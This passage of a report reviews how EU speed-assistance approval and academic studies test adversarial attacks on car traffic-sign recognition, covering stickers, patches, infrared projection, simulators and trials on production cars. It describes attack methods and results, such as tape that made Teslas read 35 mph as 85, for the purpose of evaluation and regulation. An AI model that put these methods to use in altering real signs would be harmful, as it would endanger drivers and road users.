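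The other problem arises when carmakers also use the reading to control the car's speed. Euro NCAP, which publishes European safety ratings for new cars, gives 8 of the 20 speed assistance points in its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) to cruise control that adopts the limit the car has read. The driver need not confirm the new speed. A misread sign can then change the car's speed directly, which greatly weakens the argument that ISA only advises the driver. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that implausible limits can cause harsh braking or acceleration when the reading controls the cruise control.

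### What has happened since the rules took effect

The Commission planned to finish an early assessment of ISA in real driving by 31 December 2025, but it does not appear to have published one. The assessment was to compare the different ways of alerting the driver. For this, the regulation required manufacturers to supply data on how much drivers use ISA, how long they leave it on before switching it off, and how often they obey or override the limit it gives. Approval authorities had to send combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024.

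Even complete figures of this kind would not give the error rate. A driver may override the limit because the car has misread a sign or because the driver is in a hurry, and the figures do not separate the two.

*Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), a provision of the parent law on vehicle safety, requires a report by 7 July 2027 that covers the accuracy and error rate of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) under real driving conditions. In its response to the Commission's review of road safety policy, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, welcomed the Commission's commitment to evaluate that law in 2027 (ETSC, 2026).

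Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers, ran its own tests, which are described in Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. It spent more than three weeks driving three cars over a little more than 4,500 miles. Like the EU, it calculated the share of the distance over which the cars showed the right limit. It also recorded whether each car showed the right limit whenever the limit changed.

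| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG was wrong at about a quarter of the changes but over less than 9 per cent of the distance. Its errors must therefore have lasted, on average, about a third as long as a typical stretch between changes, and the BMW's about a sixth. Either the errors fell mostly in short speed zones or the cars soon corrected them, and in both cases a score based on distance makes the errors look minor. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham did not count delays of up to two seconds as errors, so slow displays within the EU's deadline do not explain the gap.

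All three cars sometimes showed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. The Tesla had trouble with LED signs and with country roads where its map was poorer. Its errors were usually 10 mph, whereas the BMW made fewer but larger errors, a difference that neither score reflects.

Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10 per cent of those in new cars. The tests also took place on British roads, while the approval requirement applies to EU roads. The MG's 91.3 per cent is therefore not evidence that it only just passed its approval test. The results show that a car can meet the EU's overall figure on a real route and still be wrong at one in four changes of speed limit, even without an attacker.

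Because of errors like these, anyone testing altered signs on a production car first has to drive the car past the same signs without the stickers, several times and in similar light. Otherwise ordinary misreadings will inflate the attack success rate.

The Commission's 2020 draft would have scored cars on the share of signs they read correctly, as well as on distance. In its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2020), ETSC asked for at least 99 per cent for signs with a number, 95 per cent for implied and conditional limits, and 95 per cent by distance. The final regulation kept only the distance score for the road drive. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, now suggests a minimum of 90 per cent of changes, which only the BMW would have met.

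Euro NCAP tests cars on a route of at least 2,000 kilometres through three to five countries, with at least a tenth of the distance driven at night. Its testers already count an event whenever the real limit changes and whenever the car's display changes. Reacting to a sign that does not apply counts as an error, however soon the display recovers. This scoring would register an appearing attack much better than the EU's distance score does.

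Averages remain a problem even when the score counts events. On a 400-kilometre route with 100 changes of limit, one altered sign would lower the car's score by one percentage point instead of half a point. A longer route would make the score more reliable for ordinary driving but reduce the effect of that sign further. Euro NCAP (2025) treats its road test of speed assistance in lorries as an independent check on what the manufacturer has submitted, and does not intend it as statistically significant evidence of performance across Europe.

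The European Commission amended the regulation in June 2023, but the test procedures have not changed. A broader proposal to simplify technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles is before the European Parliament, whose committees had not yet published draft reports in April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU automotive omnibus* (2026).

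## Altered road signs in the laboratory, in drive-by tests and in simulation

The EU's speed limit test uses undamaged signs, so evidence about altered signs has to come from academic experiments. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues introduced the stop sign with stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017; final conference version 2018). They knew of no standard way to evaluate a physical attack, so they followed ordinary practice in the physical sciences and proposed testing in two stages, first under controlled conditions and then in the field.

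### Fifteen positions and a drive past the sign

In the laboratory stage, the tester photographs a clean sign and an altered one from the same fixed positions, keeping the camera at roughly the same height. Eykholt and colleagues used 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) from the sign. At 5 feet they photographed it from straight ahead and from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees to the side. They used fewer angles from further away, and only the straight-ahead view at 25, 30 and 40 feet. They varied distance and angle because these change fastest as a car approaches a sign.

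The network classifies every photograph, and the tester calculates the attack success rate:

S = Σ 1{f(A(c)) = y* and f(c) = y} / Σ 1{f(c) = y}

Here c is the photograph of the clean sign from one position, A(c) is the photograph of the altered sign from the same position, and f gives the network's answer. The correct answer is y, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all positions.

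Both sums exclude positions where the network misreads the clean sign. Suppose a network misreads the clean sign at 3 of 15 positions, and the stickers produce the attacker's answer at 9 of the other 12. The success rate is 9/12, or 75 per cent. If the tester counted every wrong answer at all 15 positions, the three ordinary errors could raise the figure to 12/15, or 80 per cent, although the stickers did not cause them. The correction made no difference to the researchers' American network, which read the clean sign correctly every time. It would matter more for production cars like those Thatcham drove.

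For the field stage, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and drove along a straight road towards the sign at speeds between 0 and 20 mph (32 km/h). They recorded from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until the car had passed the sign, and did the same with a clean sign. They then classified every tenth frame and applied the same formula, with frames in place of positions. They skipped frames because a car would probably classify only some of them and take a majority vote before acting. Using every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

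### Results at each position

Eykholt and colleagues built two networks of standard design and computed their attacks with full access to both. One was trained on the 17 most common signs in an American collection and classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly. The other was trained on German signs and classified 95.7 per cent correctly. They had no German stop sign to photograph, so they replaced the German stop signs in the second network's training images with American ones. They wanted the American network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 45 and the German one to classify it as a limit of 80.

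"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" reports tests of two sets of stickers on a real stop sign. One set imitated graffiti, and the other, which the paper calls camouflage art, consisted of black and white rectangles. The table shows the number of camera positions from which the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted.

| Distance | Angles | Graffiti, American network | Sticker art, American network | Sticker art, German network |
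|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 ft | 0°, 15°, 30° | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 15 ft | 0°, 15° | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 20 ft | 0°, 15° | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 25, 30 and 40 ft | 0° | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Laboratory total | | 66.7% | 100% | 80% |
| Drive-by | | – | 84.8% | 87.5% |

They also printed a poster of the whole stop sign with faint changes all over it, and this attack succeeded in every photograph and every frame. On a right-turn sign, they altered only the arrow, which produced the intended wrong answer at 11 of 15 positions and some other wrong answer at the remaining four.

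On the German network, the sticker art worked from 15 degrees to the side at 5 and 20 feet. At 10 and 15 feet, the network classified the sign as "stop", with confidence scores of 75 and 90 per cent. A laboratory can estimate a reflector's brightness between two measured angles, but a sticker attack's success or failure at one position does not guarantee the same result at nearby positions.

The laboratory results also did not show whether the attack would succeed more or less often in the drive-by test. Its success rate fell from 100 per cent in the laboratory to 84.8 per cent in the drive-by test on the American network, but rose from 80 to 87.5 per cent on the German one. The choice of test positions probably explains the rise. A camera in a car on a straight road views a sign mostly from nearly straight ahead, and from that angle the sticker art fooled the German network at all seven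 distances.

### What the protocol left open

In both stages, the researchers cropped the sign from the picture before passing it to the network, so they never tested whether a car would find the sign. The cropping also helped the attack. When they repeated the sticker art test with partly random crops, the rate at which the network gave the attacker's intended answer fell from 100 to about 70 per cent on the American network and from 80 to about 60 per cent on the German one. Both networks still gave a wrong answer in at least 90 per cent of cases.

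The researchers did not control the light, which varied from indoor lighting to daylight. They also did not sort it into classes, as road trials of markings do with climate. They compared the altered sign only with a clean one, not with a sign carrying meaningless stickers, so the success rate combines the effect of the computed pattern with the effect of covering part of the sign. This matters less when the attacker wants one particular misclassification, because random stickers would seldom cause a sign to be classified as a speed limit of 45.

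The samples were small. Each laboratory position accounts for 6.7 percentage points of the success rate, and the drive-by figure of 84.8 per cent could come from as few as 33 frames, 28 of them successes. Successive video frames are also similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate trials.

Above all, the protocol has no pass criterion. Eykholt and colleagues considered an attack likely to work in common driving conditions if both stages gave high success rates, but they did not say how high. They needed only to show that stickers could fool a network from many positions. To certify a camera, a laboratory would need a limit on the attack's success rate, a fixed set of positions and a rule for choosing the stickers.

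### Later tests

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, examined how far such results depend on the network. Researchers had repeatedly attacked the same few network designs, including the two from the 2018 work, each usually paired with its own set of signs. Pavlitska and her colleagues trained three established designs on both American and German signs. They printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them from far away.

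| Network design | Trained on | Inconspicuous changes | Visible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's American design | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Eykholt's American design | German signs | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Eykholt's German design | American signs | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| Eykholt's German design | German signs | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Design with a spatial transformer | American signs | 0% | 0% |
| Design with a spatial transformer | German signs | 0% | 100% |

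Eykholt's German network design, trained on German signs, gave the attacker's intended answer in less than 5 per cent of cases here, against 87.5 per cent in the original drive-by test. The stickers, prints and training images all differed, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it shows that a success rate is hard to interpret without the details of the network. Another network used a spatial transformer, a component that corrects for a tilted or off-centre sign. Its American version classified an image file of the visibly altered stop sign as a speed limit of 45 with near certainty, but never did so when the sign was a print on the wall. Pavlitska and colleagues also tested five general-purpose networks on image files and found them much harder to fool, so a new attack that succeeds only against the usual designs may succeed because those designs are easy to fool.

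Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined their changes to a thin band along the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice them. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight with a phone, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight ahead and 15 degrees to either side. They took 18 pictures of each category of sign and cropped them. All four of their networks correctly identified the clean signs under the same conditions. The attack succeeded in 78.3 per cent of cases on the network they had computed it for and in 43.3 to 51.7 per cent on the other three. The success rate fell with distance, which they attribute partly to the small size of the prints.

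Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, came closest to a laboratory standard, although their patches hide people, not signs. They object that most physical tests report isolated successes or success rates that cannot be compared fairly. In their protocol, a life-size cardboard figure stands behind a flat screen in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen shows each patch in turn in the same place, which removes differences in printing, pose and position. The camera records from 2 to 9 metres, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. For each patch, they average the highest detection score in each frame.

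They repeat every measurement with a blank screen and with random noise, which serve much the same purpose as the control plate on the road-marking turntable. Their tests on image files show why these controls are needed. On one detector, a patch of random noise lowered a standard accuracy score from 100 to about 78, and their best patch lowered it to about 49. Nearly half the drop therefore came from simply covering part of the person. A screen is less suitable for testing road signs because it emits light, while a sticker reflects it. It cannot show how a printed pattern looks at dusk or in a headlamp beam.

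Even under these controlled conditions, the results were erratic. The patches generally became weaker as the camera moved away, but their effect jumped at some distances for reasons that Bagley and colleagues could not identify. They also ran physical tests of the patches on detectors other than the one they had attacked, but found the results too poor to report.

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) use an infrared torch to project a pattern onto a sign. The pattern is invisible to people, but many car cameras detect it. Daylight obscures it, so light level is a central variable, and the researchers simulated levels from 10 to 5,000 lux. A network trained on German signs misclassified stop signs as chosen speed limits in 76 per cent of cases at 10 lux and about 70 per cent at 2,000 lux. The researchers also tested the attack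 physically from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Test | Distance and angle | Speed | Light | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, laboratory | 1.5–12 m, up to 60° | Stationary | Uncontrolled | 15 positions | Share giving the attacker's answer, where the clean sign is read correctly |
| Eykholt and colleagues, drive-by | From about 76 m | 0–32 km/h | Uncontrolled | Every tenth video frame | The same, by frame |
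| Pavlitska and colleagues | "From far away" | Not stated | Not stated | One approach to each printed sign | Share of all altered images giving the attacker's answer |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.5–1.5 m, up to 15° | Stationary | Daylight | 18 photographs per category | Share of photographs misread |
| Bagley and colleagues | 2–9 m, up to 45° sideways and 20° vertically | Stationary | Controlled | Six cardboard figures | Average of the highest detection scores |
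| Zimmer and colleagues | Varied | Up to 30 km/h | 10–5,000 lux (simulated) | 150 images per German sign (simulated) | Share of attacks that succeed |

Two similar results in this table are not directly comparable. Eykholt and colleagues reported 80 per cent in the laboratory and Ji and colleagues 78.3 per cent, both with full access to a network called GTSRB-CNN, but the two networks were trained on different sets of signs. Eykholt's attack also had to produce one particular wrong answer, while Ji's could produce any. If any wrong answer had counted, Eykholt's result would have risen from 80 to 87 per cent, and the result for the altered right-turn arrow from 73 to 100 per cent.

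The distances also differ. If a sign fills the width of an A4 sheet, it is 21 centimetres across, compared with 76 for the stop sign. At 1.5 metres, Ji's furthest distance, it would take up as much of the picture as the full-size sign at about 5.4 metres, which is less than half of Eykholt's greatest distance.

The choice of distances alone can decide the result. Eykholt's graffiti stickers worked at one of the five positions 5 feet from the sign (20 per cent) and at all seven positions 15 feet away or more (100 per cent). The published rate of 66.7 per cent depends on having eight of the 15 positions within 10 feet of the sign, a distance a car covers in about a third of a second at 20 mph.

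### Drawing patches into photographs

Using the same pictures for every attack is one way to get comparable figures. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) point out that physical tests involve few images and that angle, light, distance and even the printer differ from one paper to the next. Their benchmark, *REAP*, contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out how a patch would look in that photograph, so that a computer can draw any patch onto it.

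The drawing takes two steps. The computer first finds the outline of the sign and picks reference points on it, such as corners, which determine how to tilt and scale the patch. It then adjusts the patch to the light:

P′ = αP + β

P is the original patch, α sets the contrast and β the brightness. The computer estimates α and β by comparing the sign in the photograph with a standard image of the same sign. To check the method, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patches with the drawn ones. The full perspective correction placed the corners more accurately than simpler methods. The check covered only appearance and did not test whether a detector responds to the drawn patch as it does to the printed one.

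Like Eykholt and colleagues, they count an attack only where the detector finds the clean sign. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the attacked sign or assigns it to the wrong class. The next table gives success rates against three detectors for a patch 10 inches square, both on the photographs and with the simpler method common in earlier work, which places an artificial sign on a random background. The training data for "hardened" detectors included attacked images.

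| Detector | Artificial signs | Photographs | Hardened, artificial signs | Hardened, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 22.6% | 0.1% |

Tests on the artificial signs overstated the danger in every case and ranked the detectors wrongly by vulnerability. YOLOF looked much easier to fool than Faster R-CNN in those tests, but the two were about equal in the photographs. The ranking of the signs by vulnerability also changed. Lighting may account for most of the overstatement. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, attack success rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The lighting step affected the results more than the perspective correction did.

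Two larger patches of 10 by 20 inches, about the area that Eykholt used, still succeeded against the ordinary detectors on 82 to 86 per cent of signs. This makes the high success rates reported in 2018 more plausible, but suggests that they depended on large, obvious stickers.

The figures for hardened detectors need more caution. They come from tests that used one patch for each type of sign, which an attacker could print in bulk. When the researchers computed a separate patch for every individual sign, the attack's success rate against the hardened Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1 to 16 per cent. In the main version of the benchmark, with 100 types of sign, the hardened DINO missed fewer signs with patches than without them. The researchers suspect that it had adapted to particular patches and call for further work before anyone relies on its apparent robustness.

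### Driving simulators

Driving simulators can show what a car would do after encountering a sign, which a photograph taken from one place at one moment cannot. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic, to attack three complete driving programs from a public competition. They placed patches in the simulated street and let the unmodified programs drive past.

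Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs, and each of three repetitions gave the same result. Patches designed to steer it off course all failed at first. They misled the neural networks into proposing the wrong direction, but other parts of the software corrected the error. One program, TCP, compares the network's proposal with the next point on its satellite-navigation route and follows the route if the two differ too much. The attack on TCP succeeded only after the researchers switched this rule off. They calculate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

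An attack's success rate against a neural network alone can therefore overstate the danger to a car. In speed assistance, a map could similarly correct the camera's reading, but not for signs missing from the map, like those in the EU test.

Lighting in the CARLA simulator bleached the patches, and Wong and colleagues found this so hard to compensate for that they switched off lighting effects on the patches. Their results therefore leave out lighting, the factor that mattered most in REAP. The researchers also tested only two places in one town.

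In a simulator, researchers can easily prepare an attack in one place and test it in another. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) computed patches in one CARLA town and tested them in another, on 400 frames taken during a drive. The study first had to train the detectors on CARLA images, so its results apply to detectors adapted to a simulated world. Simulator studies are also difficult to compare. *ALLUDE* (2026) attributes this to the habit of building each attack around one renderer, one detector and one simulator, and offers a common system in which users can set the weather, light, objects and camera path.

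### Reconstructed scenes and the operational envelope

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) combines the realism of photographs with the flexibility of a simulator. It builds a three-dimensional model of a real place from photographs taken from many sides. The model uses Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, and it can be rendered from positions where no camera stood. AdvScene then takes a patch that an ordinary attack computed for one photograph, the "anchor view". It fixes the patch to the surface of an object in the model, so that the patch tilts and shrinks as a real sticker would when the viewpoint changes.

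The purpose is to find the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it works:

E = {θ ∈ Θ | S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the whole range under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under θ and 0 if it does not. Each condition consists of nine numbers: three for the direction in which the camera points, three for its position relative to the object, and three for the zoom and the position of the image on the sensor. A success rate gives only the size of the envelope relative to the conditions tested. The envelope also shows under which conditions the attack works, so two laboratories that tested different ranges of distance can compare their results at the distances both covered.

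Yuan and Zhang checked the method in seven real scenes, three with a road sign and four with an everyday object such as a laptop. They printed and attached the patches, photographed each scene from many positions, then rendered the model from the same positions. They measured agreement as 1 − |R − P|, where P is the success rate in the photographs and R is the rate in the rendered images. For comparison, they warped a flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto the picture, as many researchers do.

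| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted-on patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
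| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Over all the images, AdvScene agreed with the photographs to 99.30 per cent, and the pasted-on patches agreed with them to 93.54 per cent. These figures compare averages, not individual pictures. If an attack worked in only half of the photographs, and in only the rendered versions of the other half, the agreement would be 100 per cent even though every prediction was wrong.

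In the separate rows, AdvScene's great advantage is in close views from the side, where the real patch almost never worked but the pasted-on patch seemed to work in 60 per cent of cases. At 3 metres and beyond, AdvScene overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. The pasted-on patches were more accurate at those distances, underestimating it by 11 to 12 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the model matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, and they concentrate on short and medium distances in the rest of their work.

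They then tested patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs, recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. For each scene they rendered 2,457 views, changing one of the nine numbers at a time. Where the clean object might also go unrecognised, they subtracted the failure rate without the patch from the rate with it. This serves the same purpose as Eykholt's rule of counting only signs the network reads correctly when clean.

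Success often fell sharply away from the anchor view, most of all for patches meant to produce a particular answer. Patches that only had to cause an error or make the object disappear worked over a wider range, but they also weakened as the camera moved. Rolling the camera about its own axis made little difference, because the patch keeps its size and shape in the picture. In the street scenes, the envelope was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. Two detectors in the same scene had different envelopes, so an envelope describes a patch and a detector together.

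This seems to contradict the 2018 results, in which stickers worked from most of 15 positions, but the preparation may explain much of the difference. Eykholt and colleagues computed their pattern from photographs of the sign at different distances and angles, whereas Yuan and Zhang started from a single view and varied it artificially. Without the artificial variation, their patches hardly worked from any other view, and strong geometric variation considerably widened the range of positions from which they worked. The collapse is therefore partly due to how these patches were made. A more thorough attacker might achieve a wider range, so a narrow range for one patch is not evidence that a camera would withstand another.

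### What simulation can replace

These tools can replace work that is too slow or dangerous to do with real signs, such as photographing 2,457 views of every patch in every street or repeating a drive in which a car is supposed to miss a stop sign. Testers can also use them to try thousands of patches and print only the most effective, which resembles the "worst-casing" of type approval. A benchmark such as REAP applies every attack to the same signs in the same light, so the results can be ranked for that set of pictures.

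However, no computer can search the whole envelope. Even ten values for each of AdvScene's nine numbers would make a billion views. Changing one number at a time also misses combinations, such as a sign that is both distant and turned to one side. AdvScene does not vary the light or weather, and it leaves out motion blur, printing flaws, how the sticker's surface reflects light, and a car's full driving system. Covering these gaps requires a printed patch, a real camera and, eventually, a real car.

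Physical tests are also needed to check the simulation, and a check under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Simulation can overstate or understate an attack's success. Artificial signs exaggerated the success of patches in REAP, but Zimmer and colleagues found success rates of 88 to 94 per cent with simulated infrared light and 100 per cent in photographs taken with a real infrared lamp.

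The EU's speed limit regulation has no measure of equivalence for laboratory substitutes. AdvScene's agreement score could fill that gap if the regulator required a separate score for each range of distance and angle. A regulator who looked only at the overall average would choose AdvScene over pasted-on patches, even though pasted-on patches were more accurate at distances of 3 metres or more, where a moving car does nearly all its sign reading.

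## The same attacks tried on production cars

Nearly all the attacks described so far targeted neural networks that the researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. In a production car, the network is part of a closed product, and a tester usually sees only the number or symbol on the dashboard, after the car's software has filtered and stored the camera's readings. That software can affect the result as much as the network does, so an attack that fools the network in most pictures may never change the display, while one that fools it only occasionally may change it on almost every drive.

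### Early tests on single cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign reader. They worked for Harman, a car electronics supplier, and had no access to the software in the car they attacked. They guessed that fewer than one in twenty of their altered signs would work. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the ones that did would have been slow and expensive, so they first tested the signs on a television.

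They used their own network to compute about 1,500 altered speed limit signs, limiting the changes to shades of grey so that they would look like wear or sun damage. They showed the signs on the screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. A second network classified the photographs. Like Eykholt and colleagues, they left out positions from which the network misread the clean sign. About 100 signs caused an error in more than 90 per cent of the remaining views, and from these they chose a final set by hand and printed it.

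The road stage took place on a proving ground in Israel's Negev desert. The car drove several laps past clean and altered signs at 30 to 70 km/h, in different lane positions and changing daylight, while the researchers recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap.

That 40 per cent is the yield after two rounds of selection, so it is a poor guide to how often an unscreened sign would work. It does suggest that the television was a useful filter, although the researchers could compare it only with their own guess of 5 per cent.

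The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Some signs made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, and Morgulis and colleagues counted these as successes. If the car displayed nothing, they counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring an altered sign is a legitimate defence. In a test of hiding attacks, the same outcome would be a success.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is the best-documented demonstration by a company. The security firm tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a camera system supplied by Mobileye. Four computed stickers made the cars read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to see when the attack would fail, and found that the cars still read 85 when the only alteration was a piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle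 bar of the 3.

One car's cruise control could adopt the speed limit it read from the sign. When the driver double-tapped the lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The misreading now affected the car's speed, so by the EU's reasoning about speed assistance it was no longer just advice.

McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and could not fool it, though the testing was "very limited". Mobileye said its newer versions dealt with these cases. Fortune (2020) quoted a company response that pointed to redundancy beyond the camera. It also quoted an outside expert, Missy Cummings of Duke University, who saw a broader weakness in the systems behind self-driving cars. Both views fit the evidence, because a new camera may resist an old attack and still have weaknesses of its own. A certificate would at least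 have to list the hardware and software versions that the laboratory tested.

Some attacks don't involve signs. Morgulis and colleagues report that Tencent's Keen Security Lab set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on a display in front of the car. The lab also found that stickers on the road could produce a false lane, but had not demonstrated this in real driving.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

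Each of these demonstrations involved one make of car or one camera system, and researchers tend to publish the attacks that work. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested other groups' published attacks on several cars.

They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, so they call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

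Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had worked on networks other than the ones used to compute them. RP2 is a version of Eykholt's sticker attack for object detectors, SIB dates from 2019, and FTE dates from 2022. None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. In the original conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE had nearly the same success rates as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the original.

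The researchers computed each attack on two substitute networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Three attacks, two substitutes and five pairings of a car with a sign it can recognise gave 30 combinations, and they repeated each one three times. They ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, in measured light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than it would normally detect the sign, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit there.

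They judged success by what the car displayed when a driver would need the information. The display had to show a stop sign before the car reached it, and a speed limit as the car passed the sign. All three cars that read speed limits showed the limit only when they were halfway past the sign. As in the EU's track test, the signs were not on any map that could have corrected the camera's reading.

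All the cars displayed the clean signs on every run. Of the 30 combinations with altered signs, two worked all three times and 28 never worked.

| Attack | Success on other networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attack with the best published record failed on every car tested, even though the paper that introduced it had reported success on one unnamed production car. Both successes in these tests were against C2's recognition of stop signs. C2 read the altered speed limit signs correctly, so even a single car model would need a separate verdict for each type of sign.

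The two averages measure different things. The 51.6 per cent comes from success rates on academic networks, while the 6.67 per cent is the share of combinations that hid the sign from the driver. Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. But earlier tests of this kind on production cars had made only one attempt each, as Wang and colleagues confirmed with the researchers concerned.

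The study's claim to represent at least 33.2 per cent of American cars with sign recognition needs more caution. It based this figure on the 2023 sales of all five brands on the list, although it tested four cars. It also assumed that every model of a brand reads signs the same way.

### Signs that stay in the car's memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing what they detected. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds and hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the empty spot.

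Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. The dashboard showed a speed limit as the car passed the place where the sign had stood, even though the sign had been out of sight for a minute. On every run, C2 kept displaying a stop sign until it had passed the spot, even when the sign had been visible for only one second. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most. The researchers call the longer storage spatial memorization, because the car clears the sign when it reaches a certain place, however long that takes.

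The design makes sense for drivers, who need to know the limit even if a lorry blocks the camera's view just before the sign. It also means that an attack has to work only once to make a false sign appear, but must work at every moment when the car could detect and store a real sign to hide it, since one correct reading is enough to put the sign on the display.

Suppose the car has m separate chances to store a sign on its approach, and the attack succeeds at chance i with probability f_i, independently of the others. The probability of success on the whole approach is then:

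Hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

Appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

With five chances and a success rate of 50 per cent at each, a hiding attack, which has to work every time, succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. An appearing attack has to work only once, so it succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. A conventional test that averages over video frames would give 50 per cent for both.

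The number of chances depends on the car's speed:

m = d / (v · t)

Here d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the speed and t is the time the car needs to store the sign. Published experiments usually give success rates for a few ranges of distance, not for each chance. Wang and colleagues therefore raise the rate for each of the n ranges to the power m/n before multiplying. They call the resulting figures SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks.

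The formula also applies to the car tests. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than four at 30 mph. If storing a sign takes one second, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign each second would succeed on about one approach in ten at 5 mph, but about two in three at 30 mph. The true difference is probably smaller, because successive views at 5 mph are very similar and so the chances are not independent. Even so, the low speed made the attacks less likely to succeed, so the 28 failures are weaker evidence about cars in normal traffic.

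Memorization also does not explain the whole pattern of failures. C1, the only car without it, resisted all six altered stop signs, while C2, which had it, was the only car that any attack fooled. Wang and colleagues describe memorization as one possible major factor, and their data do not support a stronger claim.

### Earlier attacks measured again

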